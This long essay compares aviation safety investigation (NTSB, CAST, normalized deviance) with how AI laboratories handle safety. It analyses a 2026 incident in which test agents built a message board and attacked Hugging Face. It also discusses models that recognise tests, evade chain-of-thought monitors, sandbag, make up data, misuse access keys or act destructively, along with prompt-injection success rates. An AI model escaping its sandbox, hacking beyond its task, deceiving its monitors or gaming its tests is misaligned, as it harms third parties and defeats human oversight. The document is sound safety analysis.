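In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had descended too early on the same approach and narrowly cleared the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

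In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The reports can't show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many go unreported, but a single report can reveal a hazard that every airline shares.

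The NTSB investigates aircraft accidents. In 1975, Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation. That department includes the FAA, whose decisions may have contributed to a crash the board is investigating. The board can demand records and question witnesses, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. It issues recommendations, which the FAA has to answer. Engineers from the manufacturer and the airline help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but they don't take part in deciding the cause.

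### From one root cause to CAST

The NTSB still has to state a "probable cause", and this can focus attention on the last person who could have prevented the accident. In the Tempe crash that person was the Uber safety driver, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

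Leveson objects to the search for a root cause because a chain of events has no natural beginning. In the Tempe case, an investigator could trace the crash from the driver's phone back to the managers who rarely checked on her, and then to whoever decided that one person should watch an automated car for hours. Investigators stop when they reach a cause that seems familiar or easy to fix, and a different team might stop somewhere else.

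Her alternative is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which applies STAMP to an accident that has already happened, as STPA applies it to a design. The investigators identify the loss and the hazard, then draw the control structure that should have prevented them. For each person, organization and machine in the drawing, they ask:

1. What was it responsible for?
2. What did it do, or fail to do, that contributed to the loss?
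3. What did it know or assume at the time?
4. What in its situation made that action seem reasonable?

They then look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or a gradual loss of caution, and recommend changes. The fourth question guards against hindsight. Writing that an operator "should have noticed" a warning reflects what the investigator knows now and doesn't explain the operator's behavior.

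CAST has drawbacks too. It produces many recommendations without ranking them, and it doesn't assign blame, though a victim's family may reasonably want to know who was responsible. It also assumes that people were trying to do their jobs well, so investigators need other methods as well where somebody lied.

### Normal accidents and normalized deviance

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better investigation could prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident, he argued that in some systems the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and events follow each other too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the control system sent a valve the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, and for more than two hours the operators did not realize that cooling water was escaping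 through it.

Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning they will happen sooner or later whatever people do, and that society should abandon a few technologies. More safeguards might not help, because each one adds complexity. Leveson and others have answered that engineers can rule out classes of accident without foreseeing every cause. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, since he could always say that a complex system without a disaster had not run long enough.

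Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, explained a disaster that people had foreseen, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart because a rubber seal in one of its boosters failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analyzed the damage and decided that the risk was acceptable, and NASA flew again. NASA came to expect damage that it had once considered abnormal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

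A few engineers argued against launching Challenger in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, so an auditor checking compliance would have found little wrong. The managers had also treated a short run of successful flights as strong evidence that the shuttle was safe. A carmaker would make the same error if it treated a million miles without a death as strong evidence that its cars were safe.

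### Six lessons that Kroll and colleagues call unlearned

Kroll and colleagues draw on both traditions. They argue that people inside the organizations behind most famous disasters knew about the danger, and that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting on it. Their taxonomy lists six lessons, with disasters that illustrate each:

| Unlearned lesson | One of their disasters | How they see it in AI |
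|---|---|---|
| Organizations perceive risk poorly | Challenger: separate teams knew about the seals, and NASA never combined their knowledge | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives override safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | USS Scorpion, a submarine lost after the Navy cut safety work from its overhaul | Companies describe their work as a race |
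| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff changed their model after it showed a dangerous weakness | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Filters and guard models replace governance |
| Responsibility moves down to operators and users | Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

The bank is the most instructive case for AI laboratories because its tests worked. Its own model showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt it, but the risk department changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after rates rose. A laboratory that finds a dangerous capability faces the same temptation to change the test.

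But Kroll and colleagues selected cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how many rushed organizations with poor communication avoided one. The taxonomy can therefore suggest what to look for, but it can't predict which company will fail. Chernobyl is an awkward example for the fifth lesson, since international experts later found serious faults in the design of the reactor's control rods.

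Their main claim about AI is that safety work concentrates on components. They extend this criticism to model audits and documentation, because nobody has shown that these reduce risk. They also warn against treating a large model as one component, because this hides the many parts, inputs and human choices behind it.

They are just as critical of quick organizational fixes. A company can't install a safety culture the way it installs an operating system, they write. In experiments on group decisions, an appointed devil's advocate had little effect if the others saw the role as a formality. The written dissent that OpenAI now requires before some training runs could become a formality too. The dissenter needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

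Kroll and colleagues set aside existential risk, but their six lessons apply equally well to extinction risk, because a rushed company that suppresses bad news is dangerous at any scale. They assume that the people in a system generally act in good faith, and they say little about a model that works against its safeguards. Their lessons also come from disasters that people could investigate afterward, and nobody would be left to investigate an extinction.

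### CAST's questions and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and 13.

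The analysis below is only an illustration of CAST, drawn from these two reports. A real one would begin with interviews.

The loss was unauthorized access to another company's systems. The hazard was that agents with hacking skills could act outside the test. One could call the flaw in OpenAI's internal software the root cause, and OpenAI did in effect try fixing such flaws first. After an earlier break-in by its agents, it closed the flaws it had found on July 5 and 6 and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents found a different flaw and reached the internet on July 8.

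| Controller | What it knew or assumed | What happened | What CAST would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team running the test | The test should measure full ability, so the safeguards used in products were off | Agents worked for long periods, some on tasks that no model has ever solved | Who had to check that the tasks were possible? |
| An internal team, late May | Agents were using a message board and had reached the internet | Tests and training continued | Whom could the team tell, and did anyone treat this as an incident? |
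| On-call responders, June 27 | An alert led them to agents using the board during the test | They advised that the run did not have to stop | Did an attack look normal in a test of attacking? |
| Leaders of incident response, early July | Agents had taken over an internal service, but the significance of their messages was not apparent | OpenAI closed the flaws, and tests resumed | Who could refuse the restart, and on what evidence? |

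The third row is the most instructive. An alarm about hacking is hard to interpret when the company has told its models to hack, so the responders' advice may have seemed reasonable. This is a guess, because OpenAI's account of the day doesn't give their reasons. The responders also had little way of knowing how the incident fitted into a pattern that began in May, unless someone had recorded the earlier events and shown them the record.

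Feedback was missing in at least three places. Staff observations in May and June did not give incident response leaders a clear picture of agents cooperating. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on employees' coding agents and much less on research. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The two companies found the same stolen credentials in both investigations only when they compared their evidence.

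OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company tested the monitor on an incident it already understood. Also, staff did receive an alert on June 27 and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the report as describing warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

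No model has ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. During training, the main model had sometimes earned rewards after probing its surroundings for a way around an obstacle, and it did so more often as one training run went on. The agents expected the scorer to read their records for signs of cheating, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' motive.

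OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. Its own evidence makes "rare" doubtful. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately let the models work for a long time, and researchers told METR that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

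Perrow's account fits the unforeseen interaction among about 1,200 separate agents through a service meant to supply them with software. His second property, tight coupling, fits poorly because people had about two months to step in. Vaughan's account fits the delay better, but applying it requires evidence that staff noticed the behavior, discussed it and came to accept it, and the reports don't provide it. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so the CAST question of why each decision seemed reasonable remains open.

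OpenAI's plan of action partly answers Kroll and colleagues. Its four parts are containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Much of the plan improves components, but it also changes who receives an alert and who can stop an experiment.

### An investigation by invitation

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research had much better access than outsiders usually get. They spent six days at OpenAI, read about 1,300 transcripts with AI help and spoke at some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI invited them back twice when they needed more data. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

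OpenAI also agreed to the scope, which excluded the questions an NTSB investigator would ask first: whether the safeguards worked, how OpenAI handled the incident and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The company could remove any non-public information. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report asked for "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, required by law if necessary.

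METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators next time. It writes that this affected some of its judgments about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An accident board doesn't have this worry because an airline can't refuse an investigation. METR's investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and other copies of that model had taken part in the incident. They found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

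METR has proposed that such investigations also examine whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehavior and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts earlier. Even this proposal concentrates on the model, whereas a board that used CAST would also interview the people on call on June 27.

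### What insiders say about the organization

David Robinson's October 2026 essay in The Atlantic comes closest to an insider's account of why people at OpenAI act as they do. He blames the culture more than any particular rule. He told WBOI that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach had worked well for chatbots, but he thinks agents that act in the world need far more rigor than people can provide in a company that moves from launch to launch. According to Financial Express' *'Not nearly careful enough'*, he calls incidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

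Robinson wants laboratories to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and "careful, time-consuming planning" (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He also calls for "new science" for controlling systems that act on their own (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*), which implies that the older industries don't have everything the laboratories need. According to Tom's Hardware, he thinks he should have stayed to fight for a change, but found this next to impossible at the company's pace.

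His diagnosis matches the permanent rush that Kroll and colleagues describe, and he was senior enough to see it. But nuclear plants plan slowly because a regulator can shut them down, which makes carelessness worse for an operator than delay, and not because their staff are unusually humble. Robinson told WBOI that government could make redundancy "an expectation", which is weaker than a license. The 737 MAX shows that commercial pressure can damage a careful culture even in an industry with a strong regulator.

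OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. That is true, and it stopped all training of the main model behind the attack on July 25. But the reply doesn't explain how a warning reaches someone who would use that power. On June 27 OpenAI could have stopped the run, but the people closest to the problem advised that it didn't have to.

Three weeks before the essay, Sam Altman had drawn a different lesson from aviation. At a Salesforce conference on September 15, he said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" and named the FAA and NTSB as models (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026). He later explained that he was not equating the Hugging Face attack with a plane crash. He said companies should learn quickly from small accidents and might then avoid large ones (Financial Express, *'Trust us'*).

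Altman is right that aviation learned from failure, and small accidents are the best ones to learn from. But the learning was not voluntary. Airlines have to report accidents, and an outside board, the NTSB, decides what happened. At the same event, Altman said the world should trust the AI industry to do the right thing. That fits poorly with his aviation example, because Congress made the NTSB independent so that nobody would have to rely on an airline's own account.

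### Reporting schemes for AI incidents

Within days of the speech, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior. It had planned to collect several cases before publishing, but now promises to report them sooner, even if it has not fully fixed the problem. The first six cases were mostly small. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission to look up earnings figures in a California county, failed to get them, and made some up. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite it as a source (Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*). OpenAI had discovered both on May 25, so nearly four months passed before other developers could learn from them.

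These are the kind of near misses that aviation collects, and publishing them is useful. The laws that apply to AI companies mostly ask for something else:

| Scheme | Who reports | What counts | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Anyone who works in aviation | Mistakes and near misses | NASA analysts, who can contact the person who reported |
| NTSB | Aircraft operators, by law | Accidents and serious incidents | An independent board |
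| California's frontier AI law | Developers, by law | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe | No independent board |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Serious harm, including major security breaches | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Misaligned behavior that OpenAI chooses to publish | OpenAI |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from news stories | Harm or near-harm from AI | Nobody; editors collect the reports |

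California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents the law defines involve death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only outside a test meant to provoke deception, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the law probably did not require a report. The European code is broader, with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. From January 2027, New York's law will require reports within 72 hours.

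California also protects employees from retaliation when they report serious dangers, which is valuable when a company ignores their warnings. Aviation's scheme instead protects people so that a mechanic, for example, will report his own mistake. AI does not yet have a similar scheme through which an on-call engineer could report that she let a suspicious run continue and is no longer sure she was right.

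Such a report would have been useful outside OpenAI. According to METR, agents at other companies have also built unauthorized message boards. Without a shared reporting system, each laboratory depends on the others to publish what they have seen, much as TWA's pilots depended on United.

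## Where general-purpose AI departs from the engineering tradition

An investigator who uses CAST assumes that the people in a system were trying to do their jobs. Engineers similarly assume that a machine, such as a valve, does not try to pass its inspection. Many AI safety researchers think that this second assumption fails for capable models, and that many of the older methods therefore do not work for them. Kroll and colleagues counter that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment".

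People who call AI different usually point to some combination of six features, besides its lack of a fixed use and the unlimited size of the worst loss. A feature is new in kind if safety engineers have no method for it, and new in degree if they have a method that works much less well for AI.

### A product that recognizes its own test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software could recognize an emissions test. American regulators announced in 2015 that the software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a test bench. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

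Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, so investigators could look for it. A language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone programming it to. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that two Olmo models already distinguished tests from ordinary conversations internally before their developers trained them as assistants, and that this training made the distinction clearer.

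Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested this by having 12 models judge transcripts of both kinds. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance.

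A model that can recognize a test when asked may still ignore that fact during a task, so Anthropic looked for cases in which awareness of being tested affected a decision. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such estimates, readers can't correct the test results for the distortion.

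Direct comparisons have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat and added one line telling them it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which inserting or deleting remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

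Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of Volkswagen's gap. Telling a model that it was in a test changed little. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. This fits peralice's result, because the added line came close to revealing the purpose. The results seem to depend on the model's guess about what the tester wants.

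Researchers in West Virginia exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The same method can be applied to AI by comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, and OpenAI has started to track the difference. This works for behavior that is common enough to appear in real use and visible enough for someone to notice. It can't show how a model would behave in the one situation where it could do enormous damage.

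When models can recognize tests, it is also harder to tell whether training has worked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme. The models took fewer covert actions afterward, but they had also become better at noticing their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

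A general-purpose AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This is a new kind of problem for safety engineers, because the components they usually inspect can't do this, but it is familiar to people who guard against disloyal employees. They assume that a spy will behave well in an interview, so they limit what any one person can do alone.

### How far monitors can read a model's reasoning

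Unlike an interviewer questioning a spy, developers can read some of a model's thoughts. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, and monitors search this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble.

This advantage is shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected while carrying out sabotage tasks. These results don't show how often it would do so unprompted. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that by November, OpenAI had found GPT-6.2 Astra even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

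Google's Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding secret messages in innocent-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a complicated sabotage plan would still leave a written trail, which is somewhat reassuring. But the next model may be able to evade monitoring on tasks that are hard for this year's.

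Monitors can also watch what a model does and ignore what it writes. Forkast reports that Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone. Like a bank audit, which often finds a theft after the money has gone, this kind of monitoring may detect harm too late to prevent it.

### Abilities that nobody specified

Engineers verify flight software against written requirements, whereas an AI laboratory trains a model and then finds out what it can do. The former ExxonMobil engineer calls predicting a model's abilities before development "borderline impossible".

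Testing the finished model doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. The tests before internal release had not captured that behavior. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and restored limited use.

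Kroll and colleagues write that unexpected behavior in complex, poorly understood systems is a kind of surprise and not evidence of "inherently new capabilities". On one space shuttle mission, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, a kind of change that no requirement had covered, and the control modules then read the same sensors differently.

Engineers have long been surprised by failures such as a cracked diode, but a general-purpose AI model can also surprise its developers with a new skill. When a laboratory discovers that its model can find unknown security flaws, the safeguards around the model have to contain a more capable system than they were designed for.

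Drug development is a closer precedent. Chemists often learn what a molecule does to people only after they have made it, so regulators let companies move from small, closely watched trials to larger ones. OpenAI's limited internal release follows similar logic. But a drug trial mostly endangers volunteers, while an agent that escapes its test environment can harm people who have never heard of it.

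The missing specification is therefore a difference of degree. It weakens methods such as HAZOP, which need a correct value to define deviations, more than methods that start from what must never happen. For example, an engineer doesn't need to know everything a coding agent can do to forbid it from deleting live data.

### What interpretability offers as evidence

When an aircraft's software malfunctions, investigators can trace the fault to a line of code and the requirement behind it. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can trace a particular answer to a designer's decision. Interpretability research is an attempt to make model behavior traceable.

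Heidari and colleagues used one of the simpler techniques, a linear probe. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair they recorded the activity inside the model as lists of numbers, a⁺ for the user and a⁻ for the evaluator. The average difference gives a direction:

v = (1/16) × Σ (a⁺ − a⁻).

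They then measured how far the model's activity on a new prompt pointed along v. A high score meant the model's state resembled its state with a real user.

In all six open-weight models studied, a probe at the best layer scored a real conversation above a test prompt more than 70 percent of the time. Yet when a separate model read the answers to one honesty benchmark, it found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9 percent of them. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. A monitor that read only the text would have missed most of what the probe detected.

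When the researchers pushed the internal activity of four models toward the evaluator side of v, three mentioned tests clearly more often, so v has some influence on what the models write. But the test prompts were exam-style questions and the real ones were chats. The probe may partly detect that exam questions look different, though a model might recognize a test the same way.

Inspectors who check a weld with ultrasound know what a crack looks like, the smallest crack their instrument can reliably detect, and the largest crack the weld can tolerate. Interpretability researchers don't have the equivalent knowledge about deception in AI models. Their findings can support a claim that deception is present, but they are weak evidence that it is absent.

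Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware that the actions were transgressive. If that interpretation is correct, the model did not misunderstand its instructions, and clearer ones would probably not have helped.

Kroll and colleagues recommend traceability, meaning records that connect a system's behavior to the decisions behind it. Laboratories could do part of this now by recording who chose the training data and rewards, and why. Software developers have tools that save every version of their code, but they rarely record their reasons as carefully. Opacity is new only in degree, because carmakers encountered it earlier in pedestrian-recognition systems.

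### Attackers who choose the worst case

A storm doesn't look for the weakest part of a bridge. Attackers do, and they try again when they fail, so an average failure rate can give false comfort. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of such attacks that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed fell from

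1 − 0.9623¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent to 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19 percent.

That is a large improvement but still a poor guarantee. Real attempts also aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal and can reuse an attack that works. In another test, OpenAI let simulated attackers adapt over a conversation and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Security engineers would consider this the better measure.

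Older industries have also had to combine safety with security. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors to protect pilots from passengers. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The reinforced door worked as designed and kept the captain from getting back in.

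Developers of AI agents have to guard against users who attack through the model and against the model itself, which may act against its operators. A safeguard against one threat can weaken protection against the other. For example, hiding a model's reasoning from users makes the model harder for attackers to study, but it also prevents customers from checking that reasoning. Other industries also deal with misuse, but few of their safety engineers have had to defend a product that anyone in the world can query repeatedly.

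### Weeks against years

Certifying a new airliner usually takes several years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and by November 21 Mowshowitz was reviewing the system card of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so a safety argument that relied on reading the model's reasoning would have been weaker for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-6, less than three months after GPT-6 was released.

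The evidence also changes quickly. OpenAI revised its system card for Astra on three dates in September, correcting one set of results after a misconfigured test and replacing some of its alignment tests. Four days before Fable 5.2 appeared, peralice published a post about models that keep cheating when it is obvious they are being tested.

McDermid and colleagues explain that safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on the decision to put a product into service and looked less closely at later updates. Their approach survived big changes in technology, such as the introduction of composite materials in aircraft, but those changes came slowly.

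Kroll and colleagues point to a precedent inside the technology industry. Large online services change constantly but rarely fail, thanks to a discipline called site reliability engineering. Its main tool is the error budget. A service with a 99.9 percent availability target may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, its managers hold back new features. They must agree to this rule beforehand, and it is deliberately hard to override.

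A laboratory could borrow the error budget, in which leaders commit in advance to a limit on failures and halt launches once it is reached. But an error budget allows for some failures, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody would accept one that allows for catastrophes. The laboratory could instead limit near misses, such as agents getting past a network restriction. The pace of releases is new in degree, and it is the feature that companies could most easily change, by releasing models less often.

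### When AI checks AI

Laboratories increasingly use AI to build and test AI. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of that pace and said the model was far from replacing the company's researchers. On either account, models now do enough of the work that their mistakes can enter both a new model and the tests meant to catch the new model's mistakes.

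*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic for evaluating Opus 4.8 largely with models from the same family, because their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic has tested for one kind of bias, favoritism. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of an earlier system card, it told Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checked whether they rated it higher. Two of its stronger models at the time favored such transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out blind spots that related models share.

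McDermid and colleagues think that arguments deferring to a trusted AI adviser may be the kind of safety case most prone to common-mode failure, in which several systems fail in the same way. They think this is especially so if a model learns to game its own evaluation.

Computer scientists have known a version of this problem since 1984, when Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could secretly add a back door to other programs. A compiler turns human-readable code into machine instructions. A compromised one could also add the code that inserts the back door to new versions of itself, and nobody reading the source code would find it. A later remedy was to build the compiler a second time using an unrelated compiler and compare the results.

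A laboratory could similarly have another company's model judge the same transcripts, and have people plant known misbehavior among them to measure how much of it each judge misses. The results are harder to compare than those of two compilers, which should match, because two judges may disagree even when both are honest. The shared source is therefore an older problem made harder, though it would become a new kind of problem if a judge recognized a related model and deliberately hid its misbehavior.

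### Indifferent failures and strategic ones

AI control researchers argue that safety engineering is the wrong field to copy. Aircraft are hard to make safe because they have an enormous number of parts, though engineers understand those parts. An AI agent may be fairly simple except for one part that nobody understands and that could work against its operators. The researchers think the search for disloyal employees is a better model. They add that industries facing deliberate opponents don't usually have to prove that their risk is low, and that safety cases for security are still experimental.

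The argument is convincing for methods that rely on sampling or calculation. A fault tree that assumes independent failure rates is of little use if one component can choose when to fail, and a thousand clean tests are weaker evidence if the model could distinguish them from real use. The argument is less convincing for the systems tradition. A rule that no agent may reach the live database constrains careless and deceptive agents alike, provided that something other than the agent enforces it. Much depends on whether that enforcement can withstand a model that finds security flaws the developers don't know about.

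Kroll and colleagues largely leave that possibility aside, but their emphasis on organizations is still justified, because a program for catching disloyal employees also fails if nobody reads the alerts.

The ExxonMobil engineer criticizes both the laboratories and his old profession's methods. McDermid and colleagues want AI developers to pay more attention to context, but they also concede that traditional engineers lack established methods for analyzing a general-purpose model. If engineers apply the old methods unchanged, they will trust some results that don't mean the same thing for general-purpose AI. But laboratories that ignore those methods will lose protections that still work.

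| Engineering method | What it assumes | Does a frontier model meet it? | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance testing | The product behaves the same in tests and in use | Not reliably | Compare tests with real use, and vary what the model believes about the test |
| Verification | Someone wrote down what the product should do | Not for a general model, though a limited application can | Write constraints for each use, and widen access in stages |
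| Tracing faults to the design | Engineers can connect behavior to a decision | No | Use interpretability as supporting evidence, and record training decisions |
| Fault trees with failure rates | Failures are indifferent, and their links are known | No, because attackers choose the worst case and the model might too | Test against adaptive attackers, and enforce limits outside the model |
| STPA and CAST | People in the system act in good faith | Perhaps for the staff, but not safely for the model | Keep the control structure, and treat the model as a possible opponent |
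| Certification | The design changes slowly | No | Agree in advance which changes and near misses stop a release |
| Independent assessment | The assessor doesn't share the product's faults | Only partly when AI does the assessing | Use unrelated models, planted faults and human checks |

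## What the late borrowing cost

AI companies that ignored an engineering method lost something only if the method would have worked on their models. Fault trees with fixed failure rates probably would not have worked, but internal auditing would have. The loss is easiest to see in the companies' published policies, which several groups have scored against the practices of older industries. It is much harder to show that better policies would have prevented any harm.

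### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, such as whether a company states a risk tolerance and whether internal auditors check its risk management. A company gets 0 percent for a criterion it doesn't mention, 25 percent if it covers it thinly, and 100 percent if its treatment is exemplary. Promises that begin "we may consider" score lower than firm ones.

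Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere for each criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best company | Imaginary company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
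| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low scores. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy but mostly haven't. The researchers call this an adoption problem. Even the imaginary company does badly in risk analysis, which may be an innovation problem, where suitable methods don't exist yet.

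Only the adoption problem results from late borrowing, and it partly explains why the 39 percent figure is low. None of the 12 companies expressed a risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, as HSE does for industrial sites, although they could have done so without any new method. The figure therefore doesn't show the limit of what a company could do.

Nine of the 12 companies SaferAI graded scored zero on looking for risks not yet on their lists, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. In its first framework, in December 2023, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for new categories of risk. The version SaferAI graded no longer contains that promise.

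The scores have several weaknesses. SaferAI took the criteria from its own risk management framework, which it had adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. It also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The ranking also depends on their decision to weight the four areas equally. Without governance, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33 percent to 29 percent.

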